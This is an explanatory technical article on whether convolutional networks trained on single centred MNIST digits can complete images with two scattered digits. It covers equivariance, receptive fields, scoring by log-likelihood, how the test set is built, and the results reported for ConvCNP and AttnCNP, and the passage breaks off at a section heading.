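# Do convolutional networks generalise to images with more objects than in training?

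## The question and the concepts behind it

A convolutional neural network slides small sets of weights, called filters, across its input, usually an image, and applies the same weights at every position. The design goes back to Fukushima's Neocognitron of 1980 and has long been standard in image recognition. The question is whether such a network, trained only on images with one object, can handle images with several.

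Gordon, Bruinsma and colleagues (2019), in *Convolutional Conditional Neural Processes*, trained networks on handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 28 × 28 pixel scans, with one digit centred in a black square. Then they gave the networks squares containing two digits in scattered positions, hid many of the pixels, and scored how well the networks filled them in. This is a zero-shot test, meaning the networks are tested on a kind of input absent from training, without any further training. The two-digit images are also out-of-distribution, meaning they come from a different distribution than the training data.

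Weight sharing is the reason to expect convolutional networks to generalise to more objects. A filter that learns to respond to a pen stroke in the middle of the image uses the same weights in the corner. Mitchell and Bowers (2021), in *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap*, isolated this effect in very small networks trained to copy five-digit binary numbers. The training numbers were all even, so they ended in 0, and the test numbers were all odd. A single layer with a separate weight for each connection copied 12% of the odd numbers correctly, because training never changed the weights from the last input, which had always been 0. A convolutional layer, which uses the same weights at all five positions, copied 100%.

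There are also decent reasons to expect failure. *Conditional NPF*, a tutorial by some of the same researchers as the digit experiment, points out that neural networks usually perform poorly outside the range of their training data. It's also not obvious that a convolutional network is blind to position. Kayhan (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, placed an identical patch at the top left of some images and the bottom right of others, and trained a network with a single convolutional layer to tell the two apart. The network classified them perfectly, whereas it could only have guessed if the layer treated all positions alike. A network that can learn absolute position can also learn that training digits always sit in the centre. Finally, even if a network's output doesn't depend on where an object is, it may still depend on how many objects there are.

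### Convolution, equivariance and invariance

Applying the filter (−1, 3, −1) to a row of eight pixels gives one output per position, equal to 3 times the pixel there minus its left and right neighbours. This operation is called convolution in machine learning and cross-correlation in signal processing. The pixels at the two ends each have only one neighbour, so in this example the missing one is treated as 0.

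| Input | Row of pixels | Output of the filter |
|---|---|---|
| One pattern | 0 0 2 1 0 0 0 0 | 0 −2 5 1 −1 0 0 0 |
| The same, two places to the right | 0 0 0 0 2 1 0 0 | 0 0 0 −2 5 1 −1 0 |
| Two copies | 0 2 1 0 0 2 1 0 | −2 5 1 −1 −2 5 1 −1 |

In the second line the pattern has moved two places, and so has the response, with its values intact. This is translation equivariance: if the input shifts, the output shifts by the same amount and is otherwise unchanged. With $T$ for the shift and $f$ for the layer,

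$$f(Tx) = T f(x).$$

Translation invariance is a different property, in which the output does not move at all:

$$f(Tx) = f(x).$$

The largest number in the output row is 5 wherever the pattern sits, so it is invariant here. Biscione and Bowers (2021), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation*, attribute part of the common belief that shifts don't affect these networks to a confusion between invariance and equivariance. A convolutional layer provides equivariance, and a later part of the network has to turn that into invariance if the task needs it.

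Neither equation covers the third line of the table, because no shift turns a row with one pattern into a row with two. The output there is two clean copies of the single response, but that depends on the gap between the patterns as well as on equivariance.

Padding supplies values beyond the edge of the input, either zeros (zero padding, as in the example) or pixels from the opposite edge (circular padding). Stride is the number of positions the filter moves between one output and the next. Pooling replaces a group of neighbouring outputs with a single number, usually their maximum or average, and global pooling does this over a whole feature map (the output of one filter). The readout is the last stage of the network, which turns the feature maps into the answer.

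Padding and stride both limit equivariance. If the pattern in the table moves four places instead of two, the final −1 of the response falls off the end of the row. *Stride and Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2021) therefore describes convolution and pooling at every position as equivariant only "if edge effects are ignored".

Stride disrupts equivariance more. With a stride of two, the layer keeps every other output, so the first line of the table becomes 0 5 −1 0. Shifting the input by two gives 0 0 5 −1, which is the same response moved one place. Shifting it by one gives 0 −2 1 0, which is not a shifted copy of either result. The maximum also drops from 5 to 1, so it is no longer invariant, and a global maximum at the end of a network cannot recover the values an earlier stride discarded. *Generalization capabilities of translationally equivariant neural networks* (2021) gives the general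 rule that a layer with stride $s$ is equivariant only to shifts by multiples of $s$. Pooling layers inside a network usually have a stride too, and *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) warns against relying on them for invariance.

Instead of global pooling, some networks have a fully connected layer near the end, with a separate weight for every position. According to Mitchell and Bowers, this tends to reduce invariance. That is unsurprising, because the layer brings back the independent weights that failed on the odd numbers.

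### The receptive field

An output in the example depends on three pixels. If a second layer with a three-number filter follows, each of its outputs depends on three values of the first layer, and through them on five pixels. The receptive field is this region: the input pixels that can affect one output pixel. When every layer has stride one, its width is

$$r = 1 + \sum_l (k_l - 1),$$

where $k_l$ is the width of the filter in layer $l$. For the two layers above, that is 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) derives the formula along with a general version, in which a stride multiplies the contribution of every later layer. A stride of two in the first layer would make the sum 1 + 2 + 2 × 2 = 7.

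The same arithmetic gives the receptive fields of the two convolutional networks in the digit experiment. Gordon and colleagues list both networks for images 56 pixels wide. The smaller has one filter of width 7 followed by four layers of width 3, so its receptive field is 15 pixels wide. The larger has a filter of width 9 followed by twelve layers of width 11, so its receptive field is 129 pixels wide. Each output of the smaller network depends on a patch about half as wide as a digit's original scan, while each output of the larger one can depend on the entire image and the padding beyond all four edges.

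These widths are upper bounds. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that pixels' influence follows a Gaussian distribution across the receptive field, so the region that matters in practice fills only a fraction of the theoretical one. Training can also shrink this region. If a network always has known pixels close to the one it must predict, it has little need to learn to use distant ones. *Conditional NPF* gives this explanation for some poor completions from very few pixels.

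### Image completion and its score

Image completion means predicting all the pixels of an image from a subset of them, called the context set. *Conditional Neural Processes* (Garnelo, Rosenbaum and colleagues, 2018) treats an image as a function that maps a pixel's coordinates to its brightness. The context set gives the function's values at a few points, and the model predicts the rest. *The Neural Process Family*, the overview page of the same tutorial, gives the practical example of an aid agency that needs to estimate the number of tents in a refugee camp from a satellite picture partly obscured by cloud.

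The digit experiment uses the ConvCNP (convolutional conditional neural process), which maps observed points to a predictive distribution at every location. During training, Gordon and colleagues revealed a randomly chosen share of each image's pixels, between 1% and 50%. The network received the image with the hidden pixels set to 0, along with a map marking which pixels were known. Without that map, a hidden pixel would look the same as a black one, and MNIST images are mostly black.

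For each pixel the model outputs two numbers, the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of a Gaussian distribution: a best guess at the brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a margin of error. The score is the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability density that the model gives to the true value $y$:

$$\log p(y) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2) - \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

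Higher scores are better. A guess that is exactly right with $\sigma = 0.1$ scores 1.38. (The score can be positive because a density, unlike a probability, can exceed 1.) If the guess is off by 0.5 with the same $\sigma$, the score falls to −11.1. The same error with $\sigma = 0.5$ scores −0.73. The measure therefore rewards accuracy and heavily penalises misplaced confidence, which makes it demanding for a network tested on images unlike those it trained on.

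For a perfect guess, the score grows without limit as $\sigma$ shrinks, so Gordon and colleagues set a minimum standard deviation, which they give as 0.1. That would cap the score for a greyscale pixel at 1.38. Their printed formula lets $\sigma$ fall to 0.01, but all their greyscale averages lie below 1.38, so they probably used 0.1. The score remains a standard one. *Bridge the Inference Gaps of Neural Processes via Expectation Maximization* (2025), for example, compares models by their average log-likelihood on MNIST and three other image collections.

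The score does not measure whether the pixels form a coherent digit together, because the model treats them as independent once the context is fixed. *Conditional NPF* describes a pixel that would be white if the hidden digit were a 3 and black if it were a 5. A single Gaussian has one peak, so it cannot represent "either white or black" and can at best predict grey with a large variance. Most of the square is also black background, so a model can get much of its average score there without completing any digit.

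### What changes when there are more objects

"More objects" is a loose description of a test, because adding an object usually changes several things at once. The number of objects may be new, the objects may appear in places where training images had none, and the canvas may be larger. The distances between objects may also be new, as they must be if every training image had only one object.

Equivariance directly addresses new positions but is less informative about the other changes. A convolutional layer can run on a larger canvas because its filter simply takes more steps, but a fully connected layer cannot, because it has a fixed number of inputs. Closer spacing can produce new values. If the two patterns in the table are pushed together, so that the row reads 0 2 1 2 1 0 0 0, the output becomes −2 5 −1 4 1 −1 0 0. The 4 appears nowhere in the response to a single pattern, so any later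 layer receives a value that training never produced.

Tests with the same name can include different combinations of these changes. Gordon and colleagues kept the canvas at one size and trained on centred digits, so their two-digit images differ from the training images in the position, number and spacing of the digits. *Conditional NPF* describes a version with single, shifted digits in training and larger canvases in testing. *Convolutional Conditional Neural Process (ConvCNP)*, the notebook with the code, confirms that the two canvas sizes differ. That network has seen off-centre digits in training, but not the larger canvas. A good score on one version therefore doesn't guarantee a good score on the other.

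The answer also depends on what the network has to output. If the output is a map of pixels, as in image completion, the task requires equivariance, because the completed digit should appear wherever its visible pixels are. A class label should stay the same when the object moves, so the readout has to discard position, and a single label isn't well defined for an image that contains both a 3 and a 7. A count should also stay the same when objects move, but it should change with the number of objects. In the table, the maximum of the output is 5 for both one pattern and two, so it can't be used for counting. The sum can, because it rises from 3 to 6, but a readout trained on single patterns has never received a 6 in training. Equivariance applies even less directly to generating a new image, because a generator may start from random noise or a written description, which contain no object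 whose shift the output could follow.

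## Building a test set with more objects

Zero-shot multi-MNIST (ZSMM), the test with two scattered digits, has a 2019 version and a 2020 version. They differ in what a network must handle besides the extra digit. Both require care in spreading the digits over the canvas and scoring the completions.

### The 2019 and 2020 recipes

For the original version, Gordon and colleagues put each of the 60,000 MNIST training digits in the centre of a black 56 × 56 canvas, which leaves 14 black pixels on every side of the 28 × 28 scan. For the test set, they drew 10,000 pairs, with replacement, from MNIST's test digits. They put each pair on a black canvas of the same size and shifted the digits so that they could be "arbitrarily close" but not overlap. The digits have the same scale in training and testing.

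The rule against overlap fits the stated motivation that people often have several non-interacting objects in view. Because the background is black, the rule also makes every test image the exact pixel-by-pixel sum of two one-digit images. This favours a network that treats each region separately, and the test does not cover objects that partly hide one another.

Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-Learning Stationary Stochastic Process Prediction with Convolutional Neural Processes*, kept the test images and changed the training images. They used the standard small MNIST images, randomly shifted by up to 4 pixels, instead of centring each digit on a large canvas. They trained their networks on 32 × 32 images and tested them on completing two digits on a 56 × 56 canvas, so both the canvas size and the number of digits differ between training and testing.

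According to Foong and colleagues, the random shifts make the process that generates the images stationary, meaning that its statistics are the same at every location. This is only roughly true. A 28-pixel scan that stays entirely inside a 32-pixel frame has 5 × 5 = 25 possible positions, compared with 29 × 29 = 841 on the test canvas. The training digits are still near the middle, and the outermost pixels are black in nearly every image. The shifts do remove the most obvious regularity of the 2019 training set, in which the scan was always in the same position.

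The larger canvas also gives attention-based models coordinates that were absent from training. These models receive each pixel's coordinates as numbers, which run from −1 to 1 in the 2020 training images. To keep the digits at the same scale, Foong and colleagues let the test coordinates run from −56/32 to 56/32, or −1.75 to 1.75, so about two thirds of the test pixels have at least one coordinate outside the training range. In the 2019 version, the training images covered every test coordinate but were always black near the edges, so the attention-based network could fail the test because it had learned that the edges are black. In the 2020 version, it could fail because it had learned nothing about the outer coordinates.

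### What counts as overlap

Neither paper defines overlap. The rule could apply to the full 28 × 28 scans, to a tighter box around each digit, or only to the inked pixels, and the choice greatly affects where the digits end up. In *Neural Process Family*, Dubois, Gordon and Foong (2020) provide what they call the "official" code for both papers' image experiments, so anyone who wants to reproduce the test exactly should take the rule from that code.

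Suppose a program places two square boxes of width $b$ independently and uniformly on a canvas of width $W$, and discards the pair if the boxes overlap. Each box has $n = W - b + 1$ positions along each axis. The boxes are clear of each other horizontally if their horizontal positions differ by at least $b$, which has probability

$$p = \frac{(n-b)(n-b+1)}{n^2}.$$

The same holds vertically. Two boxes don't overlap if they are separated in at least one direction, so the share of placements without overlap is $1-(1-p)^2$.

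| Canvas width | Box width | Positions per axis | Placements without overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | 28 | 29 | 0.5% |
| 56 | 20 | 37 | 40% |
| 112 | 28 | 85 | 71% |
| 112 | 20 | 93 | 86% |

With full scans on the 56-pixel canvas, only about one placement in 200 avoids overlap. Two 28-pixel boxes fit side by side only if one touches the left edge and the other the right edge, or one the top and the other the bottom. Every scan in the remaining pairs therefore touches an edge of the canvas, and only 112 of the 841 positions occur. The two scans also always touch each other. It would be odd to describe this as "arbitrarily close", so Gordon and colleagues probably used a tighter criterion.

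Each MNIST digit was scaled to fit a 20 × 20 box before being centred in the larger scan, so 20 pixels is a natural width for a tighter crop. About 40% of placements then survive, and the digits spread over most of the canvas, though not evenly. A corner position is 1.8 times as common as it would be if the digits were placed independently. The central block of 11 × 11 positions would get 8.8% of independently placed digits but gets only 2.1% of the surviving ones. No test digit sits at the exact centre, where all the training digits sat, because a 20-pixel box there leaves only 18 pixels on each side, too few for another box.

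Other reasonable placement procedures give different distributions of digit positions. A program could place one digit freely and then find room for the second, which would spread the first digit's positions much more evenly. If only overlapping ink is forbidden, a narrow 1 can fit beside a digit in the centre. Two test sets that both contain "two scattered digits" can therefore differ a good deal in how far the digits are from their training position, though this is not an argument against ZSMM. Publishing a map of digit positions with the test images would show how far the digits had moved.

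### Separating number from position

A network that completes both ZSMM digits correctly has generalised to a new number of digits and to new positions. A poor score is harder to interpret, because the second digit may have caused the errors, or the network may be unable to complete even a single digit away from the centre.

The scores published in 2019 are not enough to answer this. Gordon and colleagues list an MNIST score next to the ZSMM score, but the MNIST images are 32 pixels wide, and for them the smaller ConvCNP uses a filter of width 9 followed by layers of width 5, instead of 7 and 3. The gap between the two scores therefore reflects the combined effects of digit number, digit position, canvas size and network design. It would help to have the ZSMM network's scores on one centred digit and on one displaced digit, both on the 56-pixel canvas.

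Work on recognising single digits suggests two ways to design such a control. *Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust Object Recognition* (2026) measures accuracy at 14 shifts, from −12 to 14 pixels in steps of two, separately for horizontal and vertical movement. Only some of these shifts occur in training, so the results show where accuracy changes as the digit moves away from familiar positions, which a single average over random positions would hide.

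*Pixel-Translation-Equivariant Quantum Convolutional Neural Networks via Fourier Multiplexers* (2026) takes the opposite approach and removes the movement. Its main benchmark places 16-pixel digits at varying positions on a 32-pixel canvas, where a convolutional network does much better than a fully connected one. The gap is much smaller when the digits fill the canvas and don't move, with the convolutional network reaching 99.15% and the fully connected one 96.74%. This supports the view that movement accounts for most of the convolutional advantage, although the control also doubled the width of the digits, so position wasn't the only thing that changed.

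For the number of objects, the following set of conditions would keep the changes apart.

| Test images | Position | Number | What the condition measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One centred digit | Familiar | Familiar | The baseline on new handwriting |
| One displaced digit | New | Familiar | The effect of position |
| Two digits at fixed places | Familiar | New | The effect of number |
| Two scattered digits | New | New | Both effects, as in ZSMM |
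| Three or more scattered digits | New | New | Whether errors grow with number |

The condition with two digits at fixed places needs its own training set. Each training image would contain one digit, centred in either the left or the right half of the canvas, and each test image would have a digit in each half, so only the combination of positions would be new. Because one half is always black in training, a network whose receptive field covers both halves could learn to rely on that, and this condition would show whether it had.

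For the displaced digit, the simplest method is to erase one digit from each two-digit test image. The remaining digit keeps its exact position, and the experimenter can reveal the same pixels around it. Comparing the remaining digit's completion with and without the neighbour isolates the neighbour's effect. This also controls for the uneven spread of positions, since both sets of images share it.

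Testing the effect of spacing requires a canvas wider than 56 pixels. An output pixel of the smaller ConvCNP has a receptive field 15 pixels wide, so it can depend on two side-by-side digits at once only if the black gap between them is 13 pixels or less. Two 20-pixel boxes can be at most 16 pixels apart along either axis on the 56-pixel canvas, barely above that limit, but up to 72 pixels apart on a 112-pixel canvas. A proper test would keep the number of digits constant and vary the gap from well below the limit to well above it. Neither canvas allows a gap wide enough to test the larger ConvCNP this way, because its receptive field is 129 pixels wide.

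If the test images use a wider canvas, the training images should too; otherwise canvas size also differs between training and test. The effect of canvas size is easy to measure separately by training on single centred digits on one canvas and testing on single centred digits on a larger one, so that only the digit's distance from every edge changes.

The original 56 × 56 canvas has room for a third and fourth digit but not a fifth, because at most four 20 × 20 boxes fit in it without overlapping. To add more, the digits have to shrink or the canvas has to grow. The generator from *Multi-digit MNIST for Few-shot Learning* (Sun, 2019) joins MNIST digits into one image, and its canvas has to widen as digits are added. Another generator, for "MNIST Multiset" data, is listed in the software directory Ecosyste.ms. It lets the user set the number of digits and their size separately, and it stores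 a bounding box for each digit, which makes it the better starting point for an experiment on number alone. The total amount of ink still grows with the number of digits, but counting experiments can address this by holding the total area of the objects constant.

### The black background

About 150 of the 784 pixels in an average MNIST scan are not black. On a 56 × 56 canvas, one digit therefore covers about 5% of the pixels and two digits about 10%, so the average score depends mostly on the background.

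The known pixels count too. *Conditional Neural Processes* trains its model to predict every pixel in the image, including the ones it is given, and Gordon and colleagues do the same in their image experiments. On average, about a quarter of the pixels are known, and a network can get those right by copying them.

An artificial example shows how much the background can improve a model's score. Suppose a model can roughly locate the two digits but can't reproduce their appearance. It predicts black everywhere except in two 20 × 20 boxes, which it fills with medium grey. The boxes cover 25.5% of the canvas. If every target pixel is pure black or white, the error per pixel is 0.5 inside the boxes and 0 outside them.

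A model that sets a separate standard deviation for each pixel can be very confident about the background and cautious in the boxes. With Gordon and colleagues' minimum of 0.1, each background pixel scores 1.38 and each pixel in the boxes scores −0.73. The average is 0.85, even though the model has drawn no digit at all. (The larger ConvCNP averaged 0.86 on ZSMM, which doesn't mean that it drew grey boxes, but does mean that its average alone can't rule that out.)

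Lowering the minimum standard deviation makes the problem worse. Foong and colleagues set it to 0.001, which gives a perfectly predicted pixel a score of 5.99. The grey boxes would then average 4.28. They found that models could get a high likelihood by predicting the background very confidently and ignoring the digits. They noted that earlier work with attentive neural processes had avoided this by using a much higher minimum.

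Their solution for MNIST and ZSMM was to use one noise level per image. The network still produces a value for every pixel, but they average these values over the image and use the result everywhere. If this shared standard deviation matches the typical error, the score depends only on the mean squared error over the whole image, MSE:

$$\text{average score} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi e \cdot \text{MSE}).$$

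The model can no longer be confident about the background while being unsure of the digits.

| Completion | Noise per pixel, minimum 0.1 | Noise per pixel, minimum 0.001 | One noise level, minimum 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.38 | 5.99 | 5.99 |
| Two grey boxes | 0.85 | 4.28 | −0.04 |

Reducing error on the digits also raises the average more with a shared noise level than with separate ones. If the model halves its error inside the boxes, from 0.5 to 0.25, and adjusts its noise to match, the average rises by 0.69 with a shared level and by 0.18 with separate levels.

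However, a shared noise level prevents the model from correctly assigning less uncertainty to an empty corner than to the middle of a half-hidden digit. This is a real limitation for a model with a single Gaussian per pixel, but the ConvNP, which Foong and colleagues introduced, can partly compensate by producing several different completions of the same image. Overall, the shared level seems a reasonable choice for a test about digits, but the resulting score measures something different from the 2019 score.

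### Which scores can be compared

The minimum standard deviation caps the score, and the difference in caps is enough to rule out comparing the 2019 scores with the 2020 ones. A score of 4 is unremarkable under a cap of 5.99 but impossible under a cap of 1.38. The 2020 scores are also lower bounds, because the likelihood of a model like the ConvNP has no exact formula and Foong and colleagues had to estimate it from random samples. They warn that the bounds can be quite loose. If one model's lower bound exceeds another's exact score, the first model is better, but a bound that falls short shows very little about which is better.

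Changing the canvas size also makes scores summed over whole images hard to compare. The notebook *Convolutional Conditional Neural Process (ConvCNP)* reports log-likelihoods summed this way. For its ZSMM network, the sum is about 2,722 on held-out images of the training kind and 1,253 on the two-digit test images, a drop of a little over half. But the test images have 3,136 pixels, while training images of 32 × 32 pixels have 1,024. The log-likelihood per pixel falls from 2.66 to 0.40, or by 85%.

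Dividing by the number of pixels is still not enough. Ink covers about 15% of a 32 × 32 image with one digit but 10% of a 56 × 56 image with two, so the test images contain a larger share of easy background. If the network handled each digit and the background as well as before, its score per pixel should have gone up. In the same notebook, the figure for ordinary MNIST, where neither the canvas nor the number of digits changes, falls from 2,908 to 2,628, so some drop is normal, but a much smaller one.

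The share of revealed pixels also matters. Gordon and colleagues revealed between 1% and 50%, Foong and colleagues between 0% and 50%, and the notebook between 0% and 30%. Reporting scores at several fixed levels would be more informative, as *Bridge the Inference Gaps of Neural Processes via Expectation Maximization* does for MNIST with 10, 100, 300, 500 and 700 known pixels.

ZSMM does not seem to have become a standard benchmark, and Gordon and colleagues called it "a contrived task". Recent work on neural processes still tends to use datasets with one main object per image. *Bridge the Inference Gaps* uses MNIST, pictures of clothing, house numbers and small colour photographs. *Exploring Pseudo-Token Approaches in Transformer Neural Processes* (2025) uses 28 × 28 images of handwritten letters and digits. Its scoring rule also differs, with known and predicted pixels together numbering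 fewer than 200 of the 784, and its image experiment consists of a single run. Its scores could not be compared with any ZSMM result even if the images were the same.

### Scoring the digits themselves

Averaging the log-likelihood over only the hidden pixels inside each digit's box avoids the background problem. The grey boxes in the example would then score −0.73 under any of the three noise models, however much black background surrounded them, if the single noise level were computed within the boxes. Because the boxes are the same size on every canvas, digit-only scores also remain comparable as the canvas grows, provided that the noise model stays the same.

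On its own, however, a digit-only score would miss ink outside the digits. A network that had learned that digits are always centred might complete both test digits but also draw a faint third one in the middle of the canvas. The experimenter should report a separate score for the background, and perhaps another for the centre of the canvas.

A digit classifier trained on ordinary MNIST scans could check whether the pixels together form the right digit, which log-likelihood does not measure even inside the boxes. The experimenter would crop each completed digit, classify it, and count how often the predicted label matches the original digit's label. This accuracy is easy to understand and does not depend on the noise model. It would also distinguish a slightly blurred completion from one that turns a 3 into a 5, though the two can have similar pixel errors.

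The classifier needs a baseline because, with half the pixels visible, it may recognise the digit without help from the completion. Simple interpolation, which fills each hidden pixel from its known neighbours, would provide one. It uses no information about what digits look like and works equally well for one, two or ten of them. The notebook already compares its network with nearest-neighbour, linear and cubic interpolation on photographs of faces. The same comparison on ZSMM would show how much of a network's success on two digits requires having learned what a digit looks like. It would be most informative when few pixels are known, because interpolation then fails, though with very few it may be impossible for any method to recover the original digit.

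## Completing two digits after training on one

The ConvCNP first interpolates, estimating each pixel's brightness as a weighted average of the known pixels nearby. Later layers turn this blurry estimate into a prediction. Because the first step is so simple, the results leave open how much the network needs to learn about digits.

### From known pixels to a prediction

Gordon and colleagues summarise the network in one equation:

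$$(\mu,\ \mathrm{pos}^{-1}(\sigma)) = \mathrm{CNN}\left(\left[\mathrm{Conv}(M_c);\ \frac{\mathrm{Conv}(M_c \odot I)}{\mathrm{Conv}(M_c)}\right]\right).$$

Here $I$ is the image, and $M_c$ is the mask, a grid with a 1 wherever a pixel is known and a 0 elsewhere. The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, so $M_c \odot I$ is the image with its hidden pixels set to 0. Conv is a single convolutional layer, and CNN is the rest of the network. The standard deviation $\sigma$ must be positive, so the function pos converts an unrestricted number from the network into $\sigma$.

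The CNN's first input is the filtered mask, called the density channel, which measures how many known pixels lie near each location. Its second input is a normalised convolution, which divides the filtered brightness by the filtered mask. Suppose every pixel in a row has a brightness of 0.6 and the filter has weights (1, 2, 1).

| Known pixels under the filter | Filtered brightness | Filtered mask | Ratio |
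|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 2.4 | 4 | 0.6 |
| Middle and right | 1.8 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Left only | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |

Without the division, the same grey area would appear darker where fewer of its pixels were known. The ratio is correct in all three cases, but it doesn't show whether it is based on one known pixel or three. The density channel provides this information, which later layers can use to set the standard deviation. *Conditional NPF* identifies the ratio as Nadaraya–Watson regression, a standard statistical method for smoothing scattered data.

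The ratio is a sensible average only if the weights are positive. With mixed signs, the filtered mask could be close to 0 even where many pixels were known, and the ratio could become very large. Gordon and colleagues therefore take the absolute value of each weight before applying the filter.

The CNN consists of residual blocks, each of which computes a correction and adds it to its input. The smaller ConvCNP has four blocks with one convolutional layer each, and the larger one, ConvCNPXL, has six blocks with two layers each. Every layer has 128 feature maps. The convolutions are depthwise separable, meaning that each filter acts on one feature map and a separate step mixes the maps at each pixel. This makes wide filters practical. Finally, a small fully connected network turns the 128 numbers at each pixel into a mean and a standard deviation, using the same weights at every pixel.

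No part of the ConvCNP receives a pixel's coordinates. Every layer also produces an output at every pixel rather than subsampling, so only the padding at the edges can disturb equivariance.

### The attention-based alternative

The AttnCNP, the attention-based counterpart of the ConvCNP, treats the known pixels as a list instead of a grid. A small network converts each known pixel's coordinates and brightness into 128 numbers. Two self-attention layers then update each pixel's numbers with a weighted average over all the known pixels. To predict a new pixel, the model weights each known pixel by comparing its coordinates with the new pixel's, then takes the weighted average of the known pixels' numbers. Another small network converts this average into a mean and a standard deviation.

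*Conditional NPF* points out that this is very similar to the first layer of the ConvCNP, which also computes a weighted average of known pixels. The important difference is that the ConvCNP's weights depend only on the offset between two pixels, so they are the same in a corner as in the middle, while the AttnCNP's weights can depend on the coordinates themselves. Training could in principle lead the AttnCNP to use only offsets, but nothing in images with centred digits favours this, because the rule "pixels near the middle are often white and pixels near the edge are always black" holds for the entire training set.

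Self-attention also uses a lot of memory, which grows with the square of the number of known pixels. On the 56 × 56 canvas, ConvCNPXL needed 1,443 MB for a batch of 16 images, while the AttnCNP did not fit on a 32 GB graphics card, so Gordon and colleagues trained it with batches of six. The models therefore trained with different batch sizes, although this seems unlikely to explain differences in results as large as the ones they found.

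### The 2019 scores

Gordon and colleagues trained each model six times. The table gives the average log-likelihood per pixel and the spread between runs.

| Model | Parameters | Receptive field on the ZSMM canvas | MNIST | ZSMM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvCNP | 113,000 | 15 pixels | 1.21 ± 0.00 | 1.18 ± 0.04 |
| ConvCNPXL | 400,000 | 129 pixels | 1.27 ± 0.01 | 0.86 ± 0.12 |
| AttnCNP | 410,000 | Whole image | 1.08 ± 0.04 | −0.83 ± 0.08 |

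Both convolutional networks did far better than the AttnCNP on two digits. The number of parameters doesn't explain this, since ConvCNPXL and the AttnCNP are almost the same size and the smallest network did best. ConvCNPXL was the best model on ordinary MNIST, so performance on single centred digits did not predict performance on two scattered ones. Gordon and colleagues found that ZSMM scores fall as the receptive field becomes very large, and suspect the edges of the image are the cause.

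The smaller ConvCNP's score of 1.18 is too high for a model that only locates the digits. A perfect background with two grey 20 × 20 boxes would score only 0.85. For the model to reach 1.18 with a perfect background, the pixels inside the boxes would have to average 0.59. If the known pixels in the boxes were also perfect, the hidden ones would average 0.31, which means a typical error of 0.18 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. These figures assume a minimum standard deviation of 0.1. If the background were imperfect, the digits would have to be even more accurate. The network therefore completes the digits fairly accurately on average.

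The AttnCNP's −0.83 is worse than the score of a model that ignores its input. Predicting medium grey everywhere with a standard deviation of 0.5 would score −0.73 if every pixel were pure black or white. Predicting black everywhere with one well-chosen standard deviation would score about −0.27. The AttnCNP must therefore have predicted wrong values for some pixels with too small a standard deviation. Predicting black with a standard deviation of 0.1 where the true pixel is white scores −48.6. Two digits cover about 10% of the image, and making this mistake on only 4.4% of the image would lower an otherwise perfect model's score to −0.83.

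Gordon and colleagues report that, in the completed images, the AttnCNP appears to draw a centred "mean" digit whatever the known pixels are. This is roughly what the rule about the middle and the edges would produce.

This failure is weak evidence about the effect of adding objects. In a separate experiment with one-dimensional curves, the AttnCNP also failed to predict reasonably outside the interval that contained its training data, while the ConvCNP still worked. That experiment had unfamiliar positions but no objects to count, so unfamiliar positions are enough to explain the AttnCNP's ZSMM score. An attention-based model that handled them might have no trouble with a second digit. Random shifts during training don't seem to solve the position problem, at least when the test canvas is also larger. *Conditional NPF* describes such a version of the test and finds that the AttnCNP and the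 simpler CNP, which averages all known pixels into a single set of numbers, both "completely break".

### The contribution of the first layer

Gordon and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the first layer one at a time to find out which ones matter, and trained each version six times.

| Version of the ConvCNP | ZSMM |
|---|---|
| Complete | 1.21 ± 0.00 |
| Without the density channel | 1.13 ± 0.08 |
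| Without normalisation | 1.20 ± 0.01 |
| Without positive weights | 1.15 ± 0.01 |
| Without normalisation or positive weights | 1.20 ± 0.01 |
| With a Gaussian-shaped filter | 1.21 ± 0.00 |

The density channel helps somewhat. Positive weights matter only if the network normalises, as one would expect, since they keep it from dividing by a number near 0. Normalisation itself makes almost no difference on images. All these differences are small, and the complete network's score also differs by 0.03 between two sets of runs of nominally the same model, with 1.21 here and 1.18 in the main results.

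Even the worst version performs much better than ConvCNPXL and the AttnCNP, so the success on two digits doesn't depend on any single refinement of the first layer. Gordon and colleagues also found that the freely trained filter had learned a nearly Gaussian shape, so the first layer does little more than blur the known pixels together.

### Strokes or whole digits

The best network on ZSMM cannot use a whole digit at once. Its 15-pixel receptive field extends only 7 pixels in each direction from the pixel being predicted, while an MNIST digit is up to 20 pixels long. For example, the bottom of an 8 cannot affect how the network fills in the top.

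The network can still do well because the known pixels are scattered at random. With a quarter of the pixels known, a 15 × 15 window contains about 56 of them, which should usually be enough to tell whether a stroke passes through the middle of the window, how wide it is and which way it bends. The network must have learned what pen strokes look like at this scale, but not that a 3 has two bowls or that an image contains one digit. Strokes look the same however many digits there are, so the high ZSMM score may show that the network learned to complete strokes anywhere in an image, which is still generalisation, but a more modest form than completing digits.

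Revealing only one half of an image would be a harder test. Any pixel more than 7 pixels inside the hidden half has no known pixel in its receptive field. Away from the edges of the canvas, the network would receive the same input at all such pixels, so it would make the same prediction for each of them, whatever the digit was. It could extend a stroke slightly past the boundary but could not draw the rest of a digit.

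We can't use the ordinary MNIST score to measure how much a narrow receptive field lowers performance, because the version of the network used there has wider filters. These give it a receptive field of 25 pixels, enough to contain a whole digit. Training both versions on the same canvas and scoring them on one digit and on two would separate the benefits of a wider receptive field from its drawbacks.

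The later notebook, *Convolutional Conditional Neural Process (ConvCNP)*, uses a much larger network for ZSMM, with circular padding. The first filter has width 11 and those in the next ten layers have width 9, which gives a receptive field of 91 pixels, wider than the canvas. Judged by eye, the network completes two digits well when many randomly chosen pixels are known. It does poorly when very few are known or when half the image is hidden, even though its receptive field is wide enough in principle. The notebook attributes this to training, which can shrink the region a network uses in practice, and suggests revealing fewer pixels in the training images.

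According to the same notebook, the AttnCNP has less trouble with half images, perhaps because attention connects every pixel to every other from the start. It can combine evidence from across a digit, but its performance depends on the digit's position. The ConvCNP works at any position but relies on nearby evidence.

### A group photograph

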